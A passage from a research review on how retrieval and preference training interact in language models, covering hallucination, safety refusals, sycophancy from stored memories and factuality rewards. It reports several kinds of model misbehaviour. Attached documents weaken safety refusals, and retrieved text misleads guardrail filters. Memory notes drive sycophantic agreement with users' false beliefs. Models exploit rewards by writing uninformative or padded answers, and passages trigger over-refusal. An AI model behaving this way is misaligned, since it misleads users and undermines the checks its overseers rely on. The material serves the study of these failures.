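where each x is the log-probability of a rejected answer. For the preferred answers, the signs are reversed so that the formula picks out the least likely. A large τ puts nearly all the weight on the hardest answer, as RoseRAG does, and a small τ spreads the weight more evenly.

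Tian and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 500 HotpotQA questions before and after the training. Without documents, the two versions did about equally well. As the number of documents rose from one to five, the trained model improved steadily while the original improved little. At five documents, the original matched the reference answer exactly on 29.0% of questions and the trained model on 39.0%. Beyond five, the original got worse as less relevant passages were added, while the trained model stayed level.

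If the two versions scored exactly the same without documents, the entire ten-point gap at five documents is interaction. Most of that gap doesn't depend on the smoothing, since RoseRAG reached 36.6%. The training apparently taught the model to find the relevant facts in a set of passages, but helped little or not at all on questions without documents. This fits the earlier point about training prompts, since all the preference pairs came from questions with documents attached.

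This is the clearest reinforcing interaction in the literature covered here, but it comes from a very small model and one question set. The score also counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so it can't show whether hallucinations fell. For the same model on the other question sets, the gap at five documents ranged from 3.2 points on MuSiQue to 45.2 on MultiHopRAG. Those comparisons include no condition without documents, and some of the larger gaps may reflect practice with a particular question set's answer format.

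### HaluEval 2.0 and the missing fourth arm

An older study, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, January 2024), came close to a full two-by-two design. It tested RLHF and retrieval on the same model, Vicuna 7B, and the same 1,000 questions, but in separate experiments, with no result for a model that had both. The questions, about 200 from each of five subject areas, came from HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 that the paper introduced and that were selected because ChatGPT answered them inconsistently.

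The researchers used GPT-4 instead of human labellers to produce the preference data for RLHF. GPT-4 listed the false statements in each of the model's answers and rewrote the answer, up to five times, until it found none. The rewritten answer became the preferred one and the original the rejected one. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it for reinforcement learning. For retrieval, they sent each question to Bing and gave the model the short extracts from the top two results.

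GPT-4 also graded the answers, splitting each into factual statements and marking them true, false or unknown. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators' in 91.5 to 94.7% of cases. Because GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers as well, the RLHF model may have learned partly what GPT-4 marks as true, a problem the retrieval experiment doesn't have.

In the open-domain questions, which come from HotpotQA, 64.52% of Vicuna's answers contained at least one false statement. RLHF lowered this to 53.75%, and retrieval lowered it to 51.15%. There are two natural predictions for the missing arm. If the effects add in percentage points, the combined rate is

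64.52 − 10.77 − 13.37 = 40.4%

If each intervention removes a fixed proportion of whatever errors the other leaves, the combined rate is

64.52 × (53.75 / 64.52) × (51.15 / 64.52) = 42.6%

The table gives both predictions for all five areas.

| Subject area | Neither | RLHF only | Retrieval only | Both, if additive | Both, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 72.59% | 70.85% | 43.24% | 41.5% | 42.2% |
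| Finance | 73.06% | 70.33% | 61.41% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Science | 49.49% | 48.50% | 34.75% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| Education | 70.78% | 68.32% | 60.28% | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Open domain | 64.52% | 53.75% | 51.15% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

Even in the open domain, the two predictions differ by only about four answers in 200, so running the missing arm would not have settled which kind of independence holds. It could still have detected a large departure from both predictions. For example, if RLHF and retrieval corrected the same answers, the combined rate would have been about 51%, no better than retrieval alone. Outside the open domain, RLHF changed the rate by less than three points, so there was very little effect for retrieval to interact with.

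The same study also tested Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, but comparing it with Vicuna, which had no RLHF, does little to fill the gap. The two models also differ in their training data and in how many errors they made to begin with. Retrieval lowered the open-domain rate by 21.5 points for Llama 2-Chat and 13.4 points for Vicuna, as it might if RLHF and retrieval reinforced each other, but it helped Vicuna more in the other four areas.

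The results also depend on the measure used. Li and colleagues also calculated the average share of false statements per answer. When ChatGPT received search results for finance questions, the share of answers with any false statement fell from 46.84% to 38.85%, but the average share of false statements per answer rose from 13.55% to 15.25%. RLHF also made Vicuna's answers more concise, so length may explain part of Vicuna's improvement.

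### Four early systems

Researchers were combining retrieval with human judgements before ChatGPT. Four well-known systems from 2021 and 2022 did this, but none was tested with all the comparisons needed to separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of human judgements.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could search and read web pages. It first learned to imitate people using a browser, and OpenAI then improved it with a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. Every version of WebGPT could browse, so comparing them isolates what preference judgements add to a model that already has retrieval. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, raters preferred its choice to the imitation model's answer 68% of the time. OpenAI also compared WebGPT with plain GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but did not test a model with the same preference training and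 no browser.

Google compared three versions of LaMDA, a dialogue model described in January 2022: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned for quality and safety, and the full system, which had also learned to consult a search tool. The difference between the last two shows the combined effect of the tool and the training to use it. No version had the tool without the quality and safety training. LaMDA's raters also labelled responses individually instead of choosing between them, so its training was not preference-based in the sense used here.

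GopherCite, which DeepMind published in March 2022, answered questions with word-for-word quotations from web pages. DeepMind compared supervised fine-tuning with selection by a reward model and with reinforcement learning, and gave every version documents. As in WebGPT, the comparisons therefore isolate the effect of preferences on a model that can quote its sources, but they include no matching versions without documents.

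Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model of September 2022, is the only one of the four whose main result concerns misalignment, in the form of rule-breaking. It could search, and its RLHF used both preferences between answers and judgements about whether an answer broke a rule, such as the rule against giving medical advice. When people tried to trick it, Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time, about a third as often as a prompted model without this training. The two models differed in both training and access to search. Without a prompted model that could also search, the comparison doesn't show whether search made rule-breaking more common, less common or neither.

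## Experiments on whether retrieved text weakens trained safety behaviour

The Sparrow experiment left open whether search changes how often a model breaks its rules. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by asking models harmful questions with and without documents, and most of their results suggest that adding documents makes unsafe answers more likely. This is surprising because an encyclopedia contains few instructions for crimes, and a model that sticks to its sources improvises less.

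### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered from its training alone, from the five most relevant passages of English Wikipedia alone, and from both together. The passages were unaltered and the questions undisguised. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

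Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when they were given documents. Also allowing them to use their own knowledge made almost no difference. To check whether the passages caused the increase, An and colleagues had two models search them for unsafe answers, then checked the flagged passages by hand. Only 5.3% of the five-passage sets contained an unsafe answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for seven of the models. The last column averages the two before it, weighted by the proportions of sets with and without an unsafe answer.

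| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |

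Unsafe passages made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain the overall rise. The retrieved passages were safe for about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. The model gave unsafe answers in seven of the sixteen categories of harm without documents and in all sixteen with them.

These figures suggest an interaction between retrieval and safety training. Zephyr, whose developers had left safety out of its training, hardly changed, while Llama-3-8B lost part of its protection. Zephyr's odds of giving an unsafe answer were about 200 times Llama-3-8B's without documents, but only about six times with them. If the effects of retrieval and training were additive in log-odds, that ratio would have stayed the same. The pattern is less consistent in percentage points, where the gap between Llama-3-8B and Zephyr narrowed from 38 to 30 but the gap between Llama-3-8B and Mistral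 widened from 20 to 28. Even with documents, Llama-3-8B, the better-trained model, remained safer than the other two.

The models compared differ in more than their safety training. Zephyr had also been trained with DPO on preferences for helpful answers, so it doesn't represent a model without preference-based training.

Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally safe without documents, but with documents Llama-3-8B was about nine times as likely as Claude to give an unsafe answer. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Their rankings mostly support this, but a model's rank gives little indication of how much protection it will lose when retrieval is added.

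The researchers noticed two patterns in a sample of unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved passages were safe. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one model was given an article on why people deny climate change and how to respond, and it wrote a misleading speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

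An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions posed without documents, whereas a prompt with documents is a request to summarise sources, which this training didn't cover. They think a model that treats the prompt this way responds as helpfully as it can. This fits the earlier point that training on prompts without retrieved text doesn't determine how a model behaves when retrieved text is added. An and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, but they found that a single passage was enough to change behaviour and that more passages tended to make it worse.

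Gemma seems to be an exception, since documents made its answers slightly safer, but it was also poor at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, often because it failed to find the information. The other models answered at least 63.6% correctly and declined at most 4.7%. Gemma's general failure to find information therefore partly explains its low rate of unsafe answers.

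### Safety training against web access

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, came closer to a two-by-two design by comparing versions of the same model. They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, first without retrieval and then as agents that could decide when to search Wikipedia or the web. For the open models, they also tested publicly available versions with refusals removed. They gave some agents safety prompts with instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards.

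The table gives refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. The web columns are for one of the study's two web agents.

| Model | Safety-trained, no retrieval | Refusals removed, no retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompts | Web | Web, safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 ± 8% | 10 ± 4% | 62 ± 12% | 68 ± 12% | 67 ± 12% | 65 ± 12% |
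| Llama 3.2-3B | 82 ± 6% | 58 ± 8% | 65 ± 8% | 75 ± 7% | 62 ± 8% | 79 ± 7% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88 ± 6% | 24 ± 7% | 63 ± 8% | 79 ± 7% | 61 ± 8% | 79 ± 7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86 ± 8% | 46 ± 11% | 57 ± 11% | 70 ± 11% | 57 ± 11% | 55 ± 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 ± 8% | – | 68 ± 9% | 70 ± 9% | 57 ± 10% | 73 ± 9% |

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Wikipedia access lowered the refusal rate by 17 to 29 percentage points in the open models and by 7 in GPT-4o-mini, where the intervals overlap. Safety prompts usually recovered part of the loss, but had no effect on the Qwen and Mistral web agents. The prompts weren't tested without retrieval, so it isn't clear whether they counteract the effect of retrieval or would make any model more cautious.

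The design doesn't include a version with refusals removed and retrieval added, so it can't measure how the two changes interact. For some models, the effects can't be additive in percentage points. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 28 points, but the version with refusals removed refused only 10% of the time, so its rate couldn't fall that far. For Llama, additive effects would predict a refusal rate of 41% in the missing version, which an experiment could check. Even with that version included, the results would reveal little about preference-based training itself, because removing refusals leaves the rest of a model's post-training in place.

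Yu and colleagues write that safety-trained models with retrieval often behave less safely than models with refusals removed and no retrieval. In their SafeArena table, however, the safety-trained models with retrieval refused more often. The claim holds for Llama in an additional test, where an agent that searched Wikipedia by meaning refused 36% of the tasks and the version with refusals removed refused 54%. It also holds in several tests of social bias, but those are harder to interpret. The researchers shortened the questions in one standard bias test to forms such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" so that a search could find relevant pages. Such a question has a statistical answer, so a model that stops refusing because it has found the statistics may have become more informative rather than more biased.

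The same kind of access improved factual answers, raising Llama's average quality score on questions about Wikipedia articles from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. Retrieval can therefore reduce hallucination and weaken refusals at the same time, which contradicts a strict division of labour between retrieval and preference training.

Further tests, all with Llama, narrow down the cause. As in An and colleagues' experiment, one document produced most of the drop in refusals. Improving the search so that it found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8% did not make the model less safe, and often made it slightly safer. On 250 harmless prompts, web access left Llama's safety score unchanged. In a separate comparison of Gemma models, the drop in refusals was smaller in larger models but didn't disappear. Wikipedia access lowered refusals on SafeArena from 82% to 24% in the 1-billion-parameter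 model and from 91% to 70% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes the model treat its task as synthesis, or that instructions to search and summarise override safety instructions. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agents received new instructions along with the documents. An and colleagues kept their instructions nearly identical across settings, so their results are better evidence that the documents themselves matter.

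### Harmful answers and merely related pages

When a search engine chooses the documents, their relevance and contents vary together. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear at least partly in Wikipedia. They tested each model with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless articles.

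The table shows how often the response contained the harmful information requested, so a lower figure is better.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, answer absent | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
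| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article containing the answer greatly increased harmful disclosure in every model, while on-topic articles without the answer mostly did not. Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each response was harmful. By that measure, on-topic articles left Gemma, Llama and Ministral at or below their rates without documents. Phi's rate rose slightly, and Qwen became clearly more harmful. Qwen refused one question outright without documents, but when given on-topic articles, it noted that they lacked the answer and then gave harmful advice from its own knowledge.

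These results cast doubt on whether An and colleagues' finding about safe documents generalises. The studies may disagree partly because they defined "safe" differently. An and colleagues flagged a passage only when two models agreed that it contained an unsafe answer, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful fragments. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded on-topic articles that even partially answered the question. They also excluded requests to write harmful content and requests for specialised legal, medical or financial advice, both of which An and colleagues had included, so the newer test would have had no counterpart to the climate speech, for example. The studies also used different models, and some models, such as Qwen, do become less safe when given harmless pages.

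Random articles made every model safer, so a long prompt alone doesn't weaken safety behaviour. But much of this apparent safety was abstention. Without documents, Phi refused one question because the act described was harmful. Given articles on gardening, Phi replied only that they didn't contain the information. The second reply doesn't show what the model would do if the search found the right page. A study that counts both replies as refusals will overstate how well safety training still works with retrieval, particularly when the search is poor.

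The choice of judge also affects the results. Pairs of the three classifiers agreed only moderately to substantially, with Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions about fraud, one classifier flagged 0.2% of responses and the other two flagged about 15%. All three showed broadly similar trends across conditions, so the direction of the earlier findings is probably more reliable than their size. An and colleagues had checked their judge against one alternative and found 85% agreement.

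Developers often use similar classifiers to filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs, and retrieved text can mislead these as well. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five such filters on the same material with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on harmful questions and 8.4% on model responses. Most of the changes the researchers could check were from right to wrong. An and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their judge only the question and the answer.

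Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse too often. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models harmless questions alongside sets of passages, and most sets included some harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, compared with 4.7% for Qwen1.5-7B. A higher refusal rate under retrieval may therefore reflect a reaction to the passages rather than better judgement of the request.

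### Stored memories and sycophancy

Besides documents, some assistants retrieve notes about the user. A memory system extracts short statements from past conversations, stores them, and adds relevant ones to later prompts. The notes may include the user's mistakes, so retrieval, which ordinarily supplies facts, can also give the assistant a reason to agree with a false belief.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view about science, medicine or a moral dilemma and the assistant gently disagrees. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on the same subject, given either the whole earlier conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly without any history but answers with the user's wrong option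 when it has the conversation or the notes.

| Model, moral questions | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with the full conversation to between 2.8% and 4.3% with the memory systems, and the highest rate for any model was 14.4%. The moral questions come from a dataset whose creators excluded controversial norms, so the expected answers have broad support. Still, a model might reasonably let a note about the user's values guide its answer to a moral question, though it shouldn't do so for a question about chemistry.

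The full conversation also contains the user's mistake, so the mistake alone can't explain the difference. The main cause seems to be extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the user admitted the error during the conversation, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate notes were just as influential. When the user was right, Mem0 led the model to correct its answers to 86.7% of the moral questions it had originally got wrong.

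Changing the notes helps without further training. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.2, using Mem0's rate of 41.0% as the baseline. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered it to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted notes with a summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of remembering facts, but it has no way to reconcile old and new information over a long history.

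In the model of sycophancy described earlier, a note can raise the chance of agreeing before preference-based training has any effect. The experiment doesn't show how much that training adds, because every model had been through post-training. Low sycophancy within a conversation doesn't reliably predict low sycophancy with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the five models with the full conversation, but with Mem0 it had the same rate as GPT-5.2. *PersistBench* (2026), which also tests stored memories, extends the problem to notes about the user's identity and claimed expertise, which models may defer to even when the new question doesn't ask for the user's point of view.

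### Training search agents to be safe and useful

If safety behaviour weakens because training didn't cover retrieval, training a model while it searches should help. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tried this with small Qwen2.5 models that could search Wikipedia up to three times per question. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on a mix of 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful prompts.

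A correct answer to a factual question earned 1 point. On a harmful prompt, the reward was

0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

An AI judge gave unsafe answers a score of −1.5 and safe ones a score from 1 to 4, depending on how helpful they were. Offering legal context or a safer alternative therefore scored higher than an uninformative refusal. Each safe search query scored 1 and each unsafe one −3.5, with later queries counting slightly less. For example, a safe answer rated 3 after one safe query scored 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), or about 1.5, and an unsafe answer after one unsafe query scored about −0.77. The training combined a correctness reward with an AI judge's ratings of single answers, and didn't use preferences between pairs of answers.

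The table compares five versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of factual questions. The WildTeaming prompts are written to defeat safeguards.

| Version | Harmful: Red-Teaming Resistance | Harmful: StrongREJECT | Harmful: WildTeaming | Correct: TriviaQA | Correct: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% | 19.7% |
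| Documents always attached | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% | 30.9% |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Agent trained only for correctness | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Agent trained with SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% |

Before the extra training, documents made the model's answers more accurate but also more harmful, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The SafeSearch agent kept the accuracy and gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model did without search. So, at least on these tests, retrieval can improve answers without making the model less safe.

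Zhan and colleagues also argue that training only for correctness makes search agents more harmful. The table supports this for PPO. With GRPO, the algorithm used in TruthRL, correctness training lowered the harmful rate on all three sets, for example from 29.1% to 23.0% on Red-Teaming Resistance. The PPO and GRPO runs also used different settings, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. Search does not always raise the harmful rate much. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the Red-Teaming Resistance prompts without search and 11.8% as a search agent, although attaching documents every time raised the rate to 21.7%.

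Simple filters could not replace the training. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the correctness-trained agent's harmful rate on Red-Teaming Resistance only from 32.4% to 30.5%. Removing unsafe documents lowered it to 31.7%, which agrees with An and colleagues' finding that such documents explain only a small part of the problem. However, without the small reward for safe queries, the SafeSearch agent's harmful rate rose from 2.2% to 8.9%.

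Much of the improvement coincided with the agent searching less on harmful prompts. The correctness-trained agent searched 63 to 73% of the time on these prompts, and the SafeSearch agent 5 to 22%. The SafeSearch agent had partly learned not to retrieve, which is a sensible way to handle a harmful request, but it is unclear how it would behave in a system that always attaches documents. Zhan and colleagues didn't report testing the trained model in such a system or with search switched off, so their results can't be used to estimate the interaction between this training and retrieval either.

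Training lowered the helpfulness of safe answers to WildTeaming prompts from 2.88 to 2.16 on the four-point scale, though it raised helpfulness on the other two sets. The 3-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildTeaming prompts after training. Each run took 300 training steps on eight high-end H100 processors, which is modest for a large company but much more work than writing a safety prompt. The same AI judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the agent may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

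## Preference training that itself uses retrieved sources

SafeSearch trained its models while they searched. Many other methods also combine retrieval with preference training, and the results depend on where the documents enter the training. Suppose the museum's page gives the ticket price as ten euros. Developers can use the page to write a preferred answer, then train the model to give that answer to the bare question. They can show the page only to a grader, which rewards answers that agree with it. Or they can put the page in the training prompt, which is the only one of the three methods that gives the model practice at reading documents.

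### Documents in the preferred answers

Retrieval makes a model's answers more accurate, so training the model to prefer those answers should make it more accurate too. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by having Llama-2 7B write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. It measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of individual facts in a text that are correct.

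| Version of Llama-2 7B | Facts correct | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no documents | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
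| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Putting documents in the prompt raised the share of correct facts in the biographies by 16.3 points, but training with those biographies as the preferred answers lowered the share by 15.6 points. All the trained versions answered without documents.

Lin and colleagues think the cause is unfamiliar information. The preferred biographies contain dates and jobs that the model never learned, and the training prompt includes no document that supplies them. The model can't distinguish which details are safe to state, so it carries the habit of stating details over to new people. In the threshold model described earlier, this training lowers the confidence a model needs before it answers.

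The figures fit that account, but DPO could also have taught the model other differences between the two sets of answers, including differences in style, since every rejected answer was the model's own ordinary output. The model's biographies grew from about 36 facts to 48, but length alone can't explain the result because the number of correct facts also fell. The experiment doesn't show how the damaged model would perform if it had documents again.

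The same study found that rewards for helpfulness can increase errors by encouraging longer answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied DPO, using the fine-tuned model to judge which of its own answers followed instructions better. A separate AI judge preferred the DPO version to the fine-tuned one in 72.9% of comparisons. But the DPO version's biographies were 22% longer, and false facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography, while correct ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6. False facts per answer also increased on two other sets of factual questions, although the share of correct facts improved on one.

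One remedy for hallucination treats factual instructions separately. It fine-tunes the model on its own answers to these instructions instead of human ones, and adds DPO pairs ranked by a factuality score, which is computed by checking each claim against retrieved passages. The final model got 47.9% of its biographical facts right, compared with 42.3% after ordinary training, and followed instructions about equally well. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many false facts, while the new model wrote a shorter one.

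The pretrained model scored higher than the final model, at 53.1%, when given five worked examples. It was more precise partly because it made fewer claims, stating only 15.3 correct facts per biography versus the final model's 25.9.

### Documents in the reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses documents only for grading. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects real user questions that call for checkable facts. For each one, the researchers store up to ten web pages found with Google.
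2. The model in training writes several answers without seeing the pages.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
5. The answer earns 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

GRPO then raises the probability of answers that earned a reward of 1. An answer with one false date among twenty claims earns 0, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout.

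"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, whereas TruthRL's ternary reward gave it 0. An attempted answer with probability p of passing the check receives p on average, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A model trained to maximize only this reward could therefore abstain on everything, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents that.

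The formula for the RLHF optimum multiplies the probability of every answer that earns 1 by the same factor, so the ratio of right answers to abstentions, which both earn 1, stays the same. Suppose the starting model answers a training question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough for the wrong answers to disappear, the trained model is right 75% of the time and abstains 25% of the time. This calculation applies only to questions used in training.

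In one test, the model exploited a low penalty weight by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the weight prevented this.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which answered without documents on every benchmark. PopQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

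| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality score | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
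| Binary reward | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Much of the improvement comes from the model making fewer claims and answering fewer questions. In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, it was right as often as before training. The training therefore changed which answers the model gave, but apparently not the facts it had learned. Documents in a prompt can supply a missing fact, whereas using them in this reward mainly trained the model to withhold statements that were likely to be false.

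Training on a general quality score, which a model assigned without consulting documents, made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. But the binary grader also checked specifically for errors, so the two grading methods differ in more than access to documents.

The binary reward left mathematics, coding and other skills roughly intact. The researchers had a rule to stop training if a version lost more than 10% on any skill test, which helps protect these scores.

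The check can fail when the stored pages are incomplete or out of date. If the museum's page doesn't mention prices, a model that answers "eight euros" still gets a reward of 1, because the reward penalises only claims the pages contradict. If the page dates from before the price rise, the correct answer, "ten euros", gets 0.

### Rewarding relevance as well as accuracy

Training on the share of supported claims lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes this to graded rewards, which give partial credit and so leave more room for exploitation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point to a narrower cause. They also graded answers claim by claim, using Google searches for evidence, but their reward has two further parts. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, it is

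F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers, since one true claim earns 1/2 and ten true claims earn 10/11. The weight λ sets the reward for detail, and μ sets the reward for relevance and general quality.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, then trained it with different combinations of these parts. The results are averages over six question sets. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

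| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answer preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. They were full of true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the accuracy reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points but made the answers more useful than the original model's.

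*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes no relevance term in its graded reward, so its comparison doesn't show that graded rewards must make answers worse. The two designs encourage different shortcuts. A model can pad its answer with safe, true claims when each supported claim raises the score, whereas losing the whole reward for any contradiction makes each extra claim a risk and favors short answers.

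Chen and colleagues also tried DPO, using pairs of answers that were similar in length but differed in accuracy. The share of supported claims rose to 67.8%, nearly the same as with the best reinforcement learning reward, but GPT-4o preferred these answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The study used different AI judges for training and testing, but no human raters.

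### Documents in the training prompt

Preference pairs can teach a model to read retrieved documents when the training prompt includes them. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focused on how the order of the passages can change the answer. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five passages in different orders. Even with the passage containing the answer fixed in first place, reordering the others produced wrong answers in 50.8% of sampled cases, rising to 85.5% with that passage in fourth place.

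To build preference pairs, the method runs the model on each question with its five passages in all 120 possible orders, stopping just before the model starts to answer. It groups the orders by the similarity of the model's internal activations and has the model write one answer per group. The pair depends on those answers and on whether the passages contain the correct answer.

| Answers across the groups | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
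|---|---|---|
| All right | Question not used | Question not used |
| Some right, some wrong | Most common right answer | Most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, though the passages contain the answer | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, and the passages lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most common wrong answer |

Such pairs can teach the model to give the ticket price when the page contains it and to abstain when it doesn't.

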